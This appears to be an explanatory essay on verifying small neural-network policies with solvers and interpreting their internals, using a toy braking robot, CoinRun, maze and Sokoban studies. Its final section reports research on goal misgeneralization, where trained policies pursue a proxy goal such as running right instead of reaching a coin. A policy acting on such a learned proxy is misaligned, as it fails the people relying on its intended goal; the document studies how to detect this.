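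Some solvers can instead produce a proof that a separate, simpler program checks. For the braking robot with floor colours between 0 and 1, both neurons are active, so the proof needs only a few lines:

- The output is (x1 + x2) − x2, which equals x1.
- P requires x1 to be at least 0.6.
- Q requires the output to be below 0.5.
- Together these give 0.6 < 0.5, which is impossible.

If the solver had to split into cases, the proof contains a contradiction like this for each case. The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility and that the arithmetic in each is right. These checks don't depend on how the solver chose the splits or found the contradictions, so the checker can be a much shorter program than the solver.

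Checking a counterexample takes only one run of the network, but no known kind of proof stays short for every UNSAT answer. A query that needs a million splits may need a proof with a million cases.

Cordeiro and colleagues describe two checkers for proofs from the solver Marabou. The one built into Marabou uses rounded arithmetic, a weakness it shares with the solver. The other, written in Imandra, a language that lets programmers prove their programs correct, uses exact arithmetic but is slower. In their 2025 comparison, alpha-beta-CROWN, the competition winner, produced no such proofs, so its users had to trust the solver itself.

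A checked proof removes the need to trust the solver's search. It doesn't cover rounding in the deployed network, and it is no help if the formula or its domain is wrong.

### Impossible states, missing states and empty domains

As with the loads in the DeepRM proof, an UNSAT answer still holds if the query includes impossible states, but a SAT answer may depend on one. Yang and colleagues tested how Aurora reacts when the sending ratio drops from 1 to as little as 0.95, and found that the output can change by more than 0.3. A ratio below 1 would mean that more packets arrive than are sent. They deliberately chose an abnormal case, so the result describes Aurora's response to a faulty measurement, not to any real network.

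Another test by Yang and colleagues starts from a delay ratio of 0.5, although Amir and colleagues state that this ratio is never below 1. Yang and colleagues don't comment on the discrepancy, and the counterexample from this test may be impossible too.

Features with only a few possible values cause a similar problem. If 0 means "no" and 1 means "yes", a range from 0 to 1 also allows 0.5, which has no meaning. An engineer can require the value to be exactly 0 or 1, but Cordeiro and colleagues note that each such choice makes the query take much more computation. It often takes less computation to start with the wide range, as Vinzent and colleagues did for whole numbers, and add the exact requirement only if the solver returns a meaningless value.

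A domain that is too narrow is more dangerous because an UNSAT result can then hide a real failure. The Pensieve proof assumes that every four-second segment takes between 4 and 15 seconds to download, which Amir and colleagues call realistic for a poor connection. But in their printed formula, all eight recent downloads take the same time. The proof therefore doesn't cover an equally poor connection whose download times alternate between 5 and 12 seconds.

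There is usually no exact description of the states a policy will meet. Cordeiro and colleagues report that people most often approximate them with small regions around the training examples. These regions are as unsuitable for finding shortcuts as tests that resemble the training examples.

A better safeguard is to check the domain while the policy is running. P is normally a list of simple inequalities, so the robot could test each new state against them and stop, or switch to a simpler controller, if the state violates any. The engineer then doesn't have to predict every state, but the robot may stop more often than its users would like.

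If the domain is empty, every query returns UNSAT. Suppose an engineer means to study nearness between 0.6 and 1 but types an upper limit of 0.5. The solver will then prove both that the robot always brakes in this domain and that it never does. Zombori and colleagues mention in passing that an UNSAT answer establishes a property only if the domain isn't empty.

The engineer can easily detect this mistake by removing the condition on the output and asking the solver whether any input satisfies P. The answer should be SAT. In a query about several steps, this test has to include the constraints that link the steps, because those constraints can contradict each other even when each state is possible by itself.

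### The model of the environment

A claim about a whole run, unlike one about a single decision, depends on a model of what happens after each decision, and a small error in that model can invalidate the proof.

The earlier proof that the braking robot never reaches a nearness of 0.7 assumed that nearness rises by at most 0.1 per step while the brakes are off. Suppose the floor slopes and the true limit is 0.15. Starting from 0.3, the robot can reach 0.45, then 0.6, then 0.75. It applies the brakes at 0.6, but they take effect one step too late. The robot can therefore pass 0.7 even though the policy is unchanged and still follows its braking rule.

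It is safer for a model of the environment to include events that can't happen than to leave out events that can. As long as the model includes every event that can really happen, an UNSAT result also holds for the real environment. The Aurora queries partly take this approach by allowing the new measurement at each step to be anything within the stated conditions.

Those conditions are still a strong assumption, because the disputed property concerns a network that keeps losing packets whatever Aurora does. On a real network, the losses depend partly on Aurora's sending rate and on other traffic. Even a correct proof would not cover a network that alternates between heavy losses and none.

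Chance events need similar treatment. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that Reinfier can't directly handle random or unknown environments in multi-step queries. For random environments, they suggest a model that allows every possible outcome and ignores the probabilities. An UNSAT answer is then very strong, but a SAT answer may describe a run that would almost never happen. An unknown environment is harder to handle because someone has to model it first, and the proof can be no better than that model.

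### What the features measure

Other parts of the system produce the numbers a policy receives. Pensieve's software divides download times by 10 seconds before passing them to the neural network, so 4 seconds becomes 0.4. An engineer who wrote 4 in the query would be asking about a download of 40 seconds.

Cordeiro and colleagues split the argument into three proofs. The first shows that the network satisfies the formula. The second shows that a network satisfying the formula behaves correctly in real units, once one includes the steps that convert measurements into inputs and outputs into actions. The third shows that the surrounding program is then safe. Solvers handle only the first. The lack of a practical way to do the second is known as the embedding gap.

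*Vehicle* addresses this gap by making the conversion part of the specification. The engineer can write "4 seconds", and the compiler works out the corresponding input. *Vehicle* can also pass the solver's result to a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs about the rest of the system. It makes sense to leave the network to the solver, because the largest network anyone had verified entirely in a proof assistant had only a few hundred neurons.

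None of this shows that the measurements are accurate. If dirt on the robot's sensor makes a nearness of 0.8 read as 0.3, the robot may hit the obstacle without violating the proved rule, since the rule is about the reading. The engineer can allow for sensor error in the query if the error has a known limit, which it doesn't when the sensor is broken. For example, if readings can be off by at most 0.05, a robot that must brake at a true nearness of 0.6 or more has to brake at every reading of 0.55 or more.

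A situation is hardest to translate into input ranges when the inputs are pixels. For the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, "the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching" translates into ranges for five measurements. Nobody can write down pixel ranges for "there is a pedestrian in this picture", because a pedestrian can appear anywhere, in any clothes and any light. Amir and colleagues chose Aurora, Pensieve and DeepRM partly because these systems take inputs that people designed to be meaningful.

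For images, engineers usually settle for small changes to one photograph, because they can describe these exactly. An UNSAT answer then shows that the policy treats all these near-copies alike, but not that it responds to the pedestrian. A second network that recognizes pedestrians could supply the missing condition in P, but the proof would be about whatever that network recognizes, including any shortcuts it has learned.

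## Looking at a policy's internals compared with querying its behaviour

A solver needs a network's weights, but the queries so far have been only about its inputs and outputs. Mechanistic interpretability starts from the same weights and tries to explain how they produce the network's behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to what the network does.

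Researchers who study a network's internals mostly work with its activations, the values its hidden neurons take for a given input. A probe is a small model, usually linear, that predicts some fact from the activations. In an activation edit, researchers change some of these values while the network runs and check whether the output changes. A circuit is a part of the network that researchers believe produces a particular behaviour. To test a circuit, they replace everything outside it with fixed values and check whether the output stays nearly the same.

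A query can establish what the braking policy does on every floor in a domain, and a study of its neurons can establish how it does so, but neither result follows from the other.

### Information that a network holds but doesn't use

The braking policy outputs h1 − h2, where h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x2), x1 is nearness and x2 is floor colour. For colours between 0 and 1, the output does not depend on colour, even though h2 equals it. A probe can therefore recover the colour perfectly, and someone who saw only that result might conclude that the robot responds to floor colour.

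Edits are a better test, but they are easy to misread. Suppose nearness is 0.3 and the colour is 0.4. Then h1 is 0.7 and h2 is 0.4, and the robot doesn't brake. Setting h2 to 0 to delete the colour raises the output to 0.7, and the robot brakes. But this edit also raises the nearness, because h1 = 0.7 and h2 = 0 are the values that a nearness of 0.7 and a colour of 0 would produce. The braking therefore doesn't show that colour matters. Changing only the colour requires shifting both neurons by the same amount, which leaves the output at 0.3.

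The same gap appears in much larger networks. In one test in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on a language model's last layer recovered the right answer 73.9% of the time on questions the model had answered wrongly, about 37 times the chance rate. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied networks that count the objects in a picture and found that probes could recover the count from last-layer activations that no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing some activations flipped the answer even though probes found little information about the count there.

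*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) treats a successful probe as evidence only that information is available, and recommends removing or changing that information to see what happens downstream. One method, amnesic probing, removes whatever the probe has identified. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), such tests showed that a probe's accuracy need not match how important the information is for the task. For a small policy, the two-copy query determines whether the action depends on a feature without the need to design the right edit.

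### The same behaviour from different parts

The reverse can also happen, with two networks that behave identically but work differently. One braking policy might have a single neuron, ReLU(x1), as its output. Another might have four neurons and output

ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(−x1 − x2) − ReLU(x2) + ReLU(−x2).

For any number a, ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) equals a. The first two terms therefore give x1 + x2, the last two subtract x2, and the output is x1. Since nearness is never negative, the two policies give the same output for every possible input, so no query about behaviour can distinguish them. But a probe can recover floor colour only from the second policy.

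The difference doesn't affect what either policy does now, but it could matter if someone edits or retrains them, because removing one neuron from the second policy can make its braking depend on floor colour.

An engineer can also use a policy's internals to decide what to query. The original two-neuron policy matches both of these for colours between 0 and 1. An engineer who saw that its colour terms cancel only while both neurons are active would know to test negative colours, where the policy fails.

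A single network may have several explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) borrows a term from statistics and calls an explanation identifiable if only one algorithm meets the chosen standards of validity. If several do, those standards can't show which is the network's "real" mechanism.

### Objects in CoinRun

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata et al., 2020) studies a policy for CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. The network receives a 64 × 64 pixel image. It chooses actions and also produces a value estimate, which is roughly its predicted chance of finishing the level.

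The team calculated how much each activation in the third of five convolutional layers contributed to this estimate. They raised all the activations together from zero to their actual values and added up each one's effect along the way. They then grouped the contributions into a few features, which turned out to match objects such as coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left.

To test these labels, they changed the weights so that the next layer no longer received a given feature. They ran each version of the policy on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused its failures:

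| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Without the left-moving enemy feature | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

The edits mostly had the intended effect. Enemies can turn round, which may explain the last figure. But when the team made the buzzsaws invisible, the original policy hit a buzzsaw in 32.20% of levels. The edited policy hit buzzsaws in far fewer levels, so the network must have other ways of detecting them.

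The method also explained some errors. In one case, the value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% because the network misidentified a yellow-brown background shape as a coin. A behavioural query would be very unlikely to find this error, because it would need pixel ranges that define "a shape that resembles a coin". However, the failure rates come from randomly generated levels of the same game, so they are weak evidence about other kinds of levels.

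The method worked worst on the policies most likely to have learned shortcuts. Two researchers rated 70% to 96% of features as interpretable in networks trained on 100,000 levels, but only 4% to 53% in networks trained on 100 levels. These ratings were subjective, and the raters could sometimes guess which network they were looking at. The networks trained on 100 levels finished fewer than two-thirds of new levels. One of them seemed to have used irrelevant background objects to memorize how much time was left in each level, so the method could still expose a shortcut.

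### Cheese in a maze network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of the maze policies that Langosco and colleagues had trained, a network with 3.5 million parameters. During training, the cheese was always in the top right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes reaches it and sometimes heads for the top right corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate, a simple model based on three distances predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would.

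A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 map of the maze. The team found 11 channels that track the cheese's position. To check this, they replaced the values in these channels with values from another maze. The mouse's most likely action at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The 11% shows that the channels also carry some other information that affects the action.

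Raising one of the layer's 32,768 activations could send the mouse to the matching part of the maze. The team scored each attempt by the average per-step probability of taking the direct route to the target. In 13 × 13 mazes, the mean score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese worked even better, so other parts of the network must track it too.

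A query could have shown that the cheese's position affects the action, but not where the network stores that position or that changing one number inside it can redirect the mouse. But the edits come with no guarantee. The team tried them only on a sample of mazes, and the edits failed for some targets, especially those far from the route to the top right corner.

### Plans in Sokoban networks

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. A type of network called DRC plays Sokoban well, although its designers gave it no planning procedure. Finding out whether it plans anyway requires looking at its internals, because a network that follows a huge list of reflexes could make the same moves.

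In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict, for each square, which way the player would next enter it and which way a box would next leave it. The predictions for a whole board tended to form connected routes from boxes to targets, and they improved when the network had extra time before its first move.

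The team then tried to change these plans in levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the probes' weights to the activations to cancel the short route and start the long one. In 200 levels where the player had to walk to the boxes, this succeeded 90% to 99% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with about 30% for random edits of the same size. When they edited the route of a box instead, it succeeded 56% to 81% of the time, compared with 4% to 32% for random edits.

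In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that probes were unnecessary for a similar network, because 59 of its 96 channels directly store future moves. Erasing what these channels had carried over from the previous step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Editing the channels also changed the player's moves more reliably than making edits based on probes. The team attributes this to the probes having also picked up channels that merely correlate with the plan.

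They then traced how the weights build a plan. Some weights extend a route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it so another can replace it.

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that an analysis of the weights applies to all inputs, unlike explanations of language models that hold for only one prompt. The weights are the same on every board, but nobody has proved that this mechanism determines every move, and 21 channels still have no label. The explanation did lead to one impressive prediction. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level when the team multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4. Although this is a single level, it is better evidence about unfamiliar inputs than the CoinRun and maze studies offer.

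### Scale and coverage

The best argument for studying a policy's internals is that it works on larger models. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers could extract features from models with billions of parameters by mid-2024, while solvers still fail on many queries about transformers with two or three layers. Studying internals can also reveal things nobody thought to ask about, such as the false coin in CoinRun.

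The best argument for queries is that they don't require finding all the relevant parts of the network. In all three games, the researchers knew that their explanation was incomplete. An UNSAT answer to a two-copy query rules out every way a feature could change the action, including through neurons that nobody has examined.

An engineer can study the internals of a policy like Aurora for ideas and check those ideas with a solver. Solvers aren't an option for a large language model, so the choice there is between internal study and behavioural tests. Barez and colleagues leave open whether current internal methods can catch the failures that behavioural tests miss.

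### Queries about hidden neurons

A solver already treats each hidden neuron as a variable, so a query can include conditions on it. To check that h2 holds the floor colour, x2, an engineer can search for an input on which the two differ by more than 0.01. For colours between 0 and 1, the solver returns UNSAT, which proves that h2 stays within 0.01 of the floor colour throughout that range. For colours between −1 and 1, it returns SAT, because h2 is 0 when the floor colour is −0.4.

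A linear probe is easy to add to such a query, since it is one more weighted sum. But the solver also needs a formula for the property the probe predicts, which is simple to write for floor colour and much harder for the future route of a box in Sokoban.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) applies solver methods to single layers of language models. Neurons in these models often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a replacement network to reproduce a layer's values using only a few active features at a time, and then label those features.

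The labels were fragile. Ladner and Althoff replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 most active features before and after. They divided the number of features in both lists by the number in at least one, so identical lists would score 1. Average scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.79 across five model families. The replacement networks may not account for all of this difference, because such a change also altered the underlying model's prediction of what comes next in 21% of cases.

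They then used threshold search to prove an upper bound on how far a replacement network can differ from the real layer over a whole region of activations. This is the same disagreement threshold, but the query starts in the middle of the model. For one layer of GPT-2, retraining the replacement network to reduce this bound cut it by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the top 20 features provably stayed in the top 20. The solver couldn't follow a set of sentences through the whole model, so they built each region from the activations of sampled sentences, and each proof covers only one layer.

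### Circuits with guarantees

Researchers usually test a circuit on sample inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) instead used alpha-beta-CROWN to prove that a circuit's output stays within a set distance of the full network's throughout a region of inputs. The query runs the network and the circuit side by side on the same input, with everything outside the circuit fixed at zero. To find a small circuit, they used the same greedy algorithm as for sufficient feature sets, but removed components instead of freeing features.

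They compared this with the same algorithm using sampled inputs, on small image networks. The regions were small neighbourhoods around sets of pictures.

| Images | Components, sampled | Components, proved | Sampled circuits that hold across the region | Time, sampled | Time, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
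| GTSRB | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

Most of the sampled circuits therefore failed somewhere very close to the pictures used to find them, and adding a few components fixed this. The proofs took thousands of times as long. They show that the chosen components are enough in a small region, but not what those components compute.

The greedy algorithm is less reliable here than it was for sufficient feature sets. Suppose a network's output is the sum of three neurons, which hold the nearness, the floor colour and minus the floor colour. The nearness neuron alone reproduces the output, but removing only one of the colour neurons changes it, so the algorithm keeps all three. Hadad and colleagues prove that one pass of the algorithm gives a minimal circuit under a stricter test. The circuit must also match the network when the removed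 components take any values that inputs in the domain can give them, and those values must be able to occur in any combination.

*Certified Circuits*, by Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), offers a different guarantee, which covers changes to the examples used to find the circuit. Their method deletes examples at random, runs any circuit-finding program on the rest, and repeats this many times. It keeps a component that appears in more than a share τ of the runs, and leaves undecided any component without a clear majority either way. If each example is deleted with probability p, the decision on a component stays the same for up to

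log(1.5 − τ) / log p

additions, removals or swaps of examples, rounded down. With τ and p both 0.9, that is four changes.

This method doesn't need a solver, and it worked on GPT-2 and on standard image networks. The resulting circuits were up to 56% more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. One circuit for recognizing crocodiles lost a neuron that responded to birds. The method guarantees only that the program would choose the same components again, with high statistical confidence rather than certainty. It doesn't prove that the circuit behaves like the network.

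### How understanding shortens a proof

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the braking policy's output is at least 0.6 whenever nearness is at least 0.6, for colours between 0 and 1. With both features rounded to two decimals, checking every case takes 4,141 runs. Bounding each neuron separately is much quicker but, as before, proves only that the output is at least −0.4. Someone who understands that the colour cancels can finish the proof in one line.

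Jason Gross (not the developer of COOL-MC, who shares his surname), Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea on 151 small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Each transformer reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. On average, the transformers were right on 99.92% of the about 16.8 million possible sequences.

From the weights, the team worked out that a transformer gives more attention to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its share of attention by about 3.4, and the order of the numbers hardly matters. They used these facts to write shorter proofs that accuracy is at least a certain level:

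| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the numbers well below the largest and assume the worst of each group | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, but bound related parts separately | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof works because, in this type of transformer, correct answers on certain simpler sequences guarantee a correct answer on the full one. The third relies on the transformer giving little attention to small numbers. The last two proofs differ by the same step as in the braking example. When two parts of a sum depend on the same number, the third proof first moves most of that dependence into one part, so that the two parts can't be calculated with different values for that number.

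The team compared 102 such proof strategies. They measured understanding by how many numbers an explanation leaves to be found by checking the network. Running every sequence leaves about a billion, while the second proof leaves about 16,000. Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer, but they also gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs that used the same simplification, the guarantee tended to be stronger for transformers that it fitted better.

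A wrong explanation weakens the guarantee that a compact proof gives, but it can't make the proof false, because the proof's argument holds for any weights. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations, since accurate explanations give stronger guarantees and simple ones give shorter proofs.

The main obstacle is the part of a network that nobody can explain. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues simplified several of a transformer's weight matrices separately, which introduced a small error in each. They couldn't explain how these errors combine, so their proof had to cover the worst combination. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, too large to guarantee anything useful. These transformers have only one layer, and the team expects errors may compound in the same way across the layers of larger networks.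 They suggest that future work might have to settle for estimates of what typically happens instead of proofs about the worst case.

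## What solver queries can show about a policy's goal

A solver query can provide evidence for or against a claim about a policy's goal if certain premises hold. Neither a query nor a study of the network's internals can show the goal directly, because a claim about a goal is a claim about where a whole series of actions leads, including in situations that never came up in training. The experiments on policies with the wrong goal show what the premises have to cover.

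### Running past the coin

In CoinRun, the game from the previous section, the character starts at the left of each level, and the only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained policies on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random reachable places. The policies still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

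Even a policy that can't see the coin will sometimes hit it by accident, so the team estimated how often a policy would miss an "invisible" coin. Their policies missed the real coin less often than that, even when the coin had always been at the end during training. The coin therefore probably influences them somewhat, and a two-copy query about its position would probably return SAT. The experiment shows which target the policies usually favor when the two conflict, but it doesn't show that they ignore the coin.

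"Run to the end" could also mean either moving right or moving to the wall. To distinguish these, the team made the end wall permeable. The policy reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time, so "move right" fits better. The critic, the part of the training system that estimates future reward, assigned its highest values to positions just left of the wall, with no discernible difference when a coin was visible.

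The same team trained a mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The mouse chose the gem 89% of the time. In another task, a policy collected keys and earned a reward for each chest it opened. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so every key was useful. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the policy still detoured to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

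### How many training levels it takes

Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied such mixtures more systematically. They call a maze C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal earns a true reward more than C below the best possible.

As the first section explained, training can accept a policy that pursues the proxy if C-distinguishing mazes are rare enough. If these mazes make up a larger fraction β of those the policy faces in use, it can fall more than βC short of the best true reward on the mazes in use. With β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, the shortfall can exceed 0.45 out of 1.

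Abdel Sadek and colleagues' remedy is to train the policy to minimize regret, the gap between the best possible reward in a maze and the reward the policy earns. An adversary picks the mazes where regret is greatest, and training tries to make that regret small. A mouse that goes to the corner and ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary would keep choosing those mazes. They prove that any policy within ε of the optimum for this kind of training is also within ε of the best true reward for every mixture of the same mazes.

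Real training methods only approximate this. The team tested them on three grid-world tasks. When they drew levels at random from a fixed mixture, policies learned the proxy unless at least about 10% of the levels were distinguishing, both for cheese in a corner and for keys and chests. For cheese on a dish, where the proxy was to reach the dish, 1% was enough to prevent this. With cheese in a corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%, and some at lower shares. But one of them did worse than random sampling on keys and chests, because its estimates of how much reward a level offered were wrong.

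These thresholds vary too much between tasks to show what a particular policy learned, so researchers have to test the policy itself. The team did this in one maze, keeping the walls and the mouse's starting place fixed while placing the cheese in 122 positions. Policies trained with more distinguishing levels or better methods reached the cheese from a larger share of the positions. Many policies therefore seem to fall between a pure cheese-seeker and a pure corner-seeker.

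### A wrong goal or a lack of skill

A low reward in a new maze can mean that the mouse is heading for the wrong place or that it is lost. The difference affects what to do next. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a policy that plans with a model of how the world changes and a model of what is rewarding. If the second model is systematically biased, improving the first should make the policy more competent at pursuing the wrong goal.

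Langosco and colleagues give a formal test that separates the two failures. It compares two explanations of a run:

- **An agent** pursues some reward. The test calculates how likely the run would be for each reward on a list, and averages the results using weights chosen in advance.
- **A device** follows some fixed policy that need not have a goal. The test averages over a list of such policies in the same way.

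A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new environment but its runs there are, on average, more likely under the explanation that it is an agent. On a small grid, the calculated probability of being an agent was 0.9999 for a policy that went to the goal's old position and 0.07 for one that got stuck when its own starting position changed.

The test gives sensible results here, where the list of rewards has one entry for each square the agent could want to reach. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that such a list is hard to write for larger environments and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable.

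### Six hundred placements

An example small enough to check by hand shows what queries can add. An agent and a coin are on different cells of a 5 × 5 grid, which allows 25 × 24 = 600 placements. The policy receives the column and row of each and moves the agent up, down, left or right. In training, the coin is always in the top right corner, so training covers 24 of the 600 placements.

The candidate goals are "reach the coin" and "reach the corner". A move fits a goal if it reduces the Manhattan distance to that goal's target, which is the number of columns plus the number of rows between the agent and the target. A goal-separating state is one in which no move fits both candidate goals.

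Only moves up or right serve the corner goal, so no move serves both goals when the coin is neither above the agent nor to its right. If the agent is in column x and row y, counting from the bottom left, the coin can be in xy − 1 such cells. Summed over all agent positions, this gives 200 placements. In 24 of them the agent is already in the corner, so no move serves the corner goal, which leaves 176. None of these 176 occurs in training, because the coin is then always in the corner, which is above the agent or to its right.

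Now take three policies. One always moves towards the coin, and another always moves towards the corner. The third moves towards the coin if it is at most two steps away, and otherwise towards the corner. If they break ties in the same way, all three act identically in training. On the 176 goal-separating placements, they differ:

| Policy | Moves towards coin | Moves towards corner | Query for a move not towards the coin | Query for a move not towards the corner |
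|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-seeker | 176 | 0 | UNSAT | SAT |
| Corner-seeker | 0 | 176 | SAT | UNSAT |
| Nearby coins only | 81 | 95 | SAT | SAT |

Over the 24 training placements, all six answers would be UNSAT.

The last policy resembles a real maze network studied by Mini and colleagues. They conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on the context, and distances helped them predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese.

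With only 600 inputs, an engineer can run the policy on all of them without a solver. Even random placements would be goal-separating 29% of the time. A solver becomes useful when positions are continuous or the policy has more features, because then nobody can list every state.

A goal-separating state is also more informative than a distinguishing maze. Suppose the agent is in the bottom left corner and the coin is directly above it. The maze is distinguishing because moving right is a good way to reach the top right corner but a bad way to reach the coin. But moving up serves both goals, so if the policy moves up, we can't tell which goal it is pursuing.

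### Four premises

The step from a query to a claim about the goal needs four premises:

1. The engineer has a list of candidate goals.
2. Each candidate predicts which actions are acceptable in each state.
3. The input domain contains goal-separating states.
4. The policy acts competently in those states.

If the policy is competent, a SAT answer refutes a candidate goal, because the solver returns a state where the policy does something the goal doesn't recommend. An UNSAT answer proves that the policy does what the candidate goal recommends in every state in the domain. It also rules out any rival goal that recommends different actions in some of those states.

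The list of candidate goals is the weakest premise, because it may omit the rule the policy follows. On the grid, two SAT answers show that neither candidate fits the nearby-coins policy, but they don't identify the rule it does follow. An engineer who suspects that distance matters can find the two-step limit by threshold search. Comparing separately trained policies can suggest other candidates, unless the policies all share the same shortcut.

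A single goal may also be the wrong kind of description for a policy. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 policies to reach a coloured shape in a maze, such as a red cross, then trained most of them further on a different object. They then gave each policy a choice between two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects with 100 runs per pair. This approximates a search for goal-separating states by sampling.

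Each object received a score, and a policy is more likely to choose the object with the higher score. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the rest, compared with 50% for guessing. Each policy therefore had something like a ranking of objects, most of which had never been its target. Shape generally mattered more than colour, although Langosco and colleagues' mouse had mostly chosen by colour. Features of the first target often kept some of their value after training on the second.

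Working out which actions each candidate goal predicts is easy on an empty grid. It is harder in CoinRun, where a character whose goal is the coin may first have to move away from it to dodge an enemy. The engineer would need to determine the best moves for every candidate goal in every state, then express them as solver constraints.

The policy's competence matters because a single exception is enough for a SAT answer. A policy that moves towards the coin in 175 of the 176 placements fails the query, but it is better described as a coin-seeker with a fault than as not a coin-seeker. It therefore helps to count the exceptions, or to divide the domain to see where they lie.

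Competence is also hard to judge from one move. In 36 of the 176 placements, each of the four moves brings the agent closer to either the coin or the corner. A policy that moves at random in these placements always appears to pursue one goal or the other.

### One move and a pursuit

A policy could move towards the coin when the coin is an odd number of steps away and towards the corner when it is an even number away. This policy performs perfectly in training, where the coin is in the corner. In a goal-separating placement with the coin three steps away, it alternates forever between moving closer to the coin and moving away. It moves towards the coin in 96 of the 176 placements but reaches it only in the 38 where it starts next to the coin. If we counted only single moves, the policy would seem to have a slight preference for coins.

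For the coin-seeker, by contrast, a proof about single moves is enough. If every move reduces the distance to the coin by one, the agent reaches it within eight steps from anywhere on the grid. This also assumes that the moves work as described and that the coin stays still.

The argument needs a quantity that falls at every step. In a maze with walls, the straight-line distance to the cheese doesn't work, because the path may lead away from the cheese at first. The length of the shortest open path would work, but it has to be calculated for each maze. Without such a quantity, the engineer has to unroll the policy over many steps, which makes the query much larger.

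### Several rewards for the same behaviour

Even a complete record of a policy's actions doesn't determine a unique reward. Researchers met this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring a reward from behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell describe the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. This set always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal under it.

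Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out exactly how much remains open in a fixed environment. Suppose an observer knows every optimal action in every state. The observer can then change the reward from R1 to R2 without a visible effect if there is a function Ψ, which gives each state a value, such that

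expected value of R2 + γ · Ψ(next state) ≤ Ψ(state)

for every action, with equality exactly for the actions that are optimal under R1. Ψ then gives the value of each state under the new reward, and the condition means that the same actions are still the best ones.

Some of these changes, such as doubling every reward, never alter the agent's decisions, but others matter as soon as the environment changes. On the grid, one reward might give 1 point for reaching the coin, while another takes away 1 point for every step until the agent gets there. Both make the shortest route to the coin optimal in all 600 placements. If someone then adds an exit that ends the run, an agent with the first reward still goes for the coin, while an agent with the second leaves by the exit whenever the exit is closer.

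Amin and Singh distinguish these cases in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They show that the doubling kind of ambiguity is unavoidable but in some ways superficial, and that an observer can remove the other kind by choosing the right environments. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that behaviour under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward when the policy includes a set amount of randomness.

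A query over a wide domain has some of the same benefit, because it tests the policy in situations that training left out. But these results assume that the agent acts optimally, or nearly so, for the same reward in every environment. A trained network's behavior in a new environment may not fit any sensible reward.

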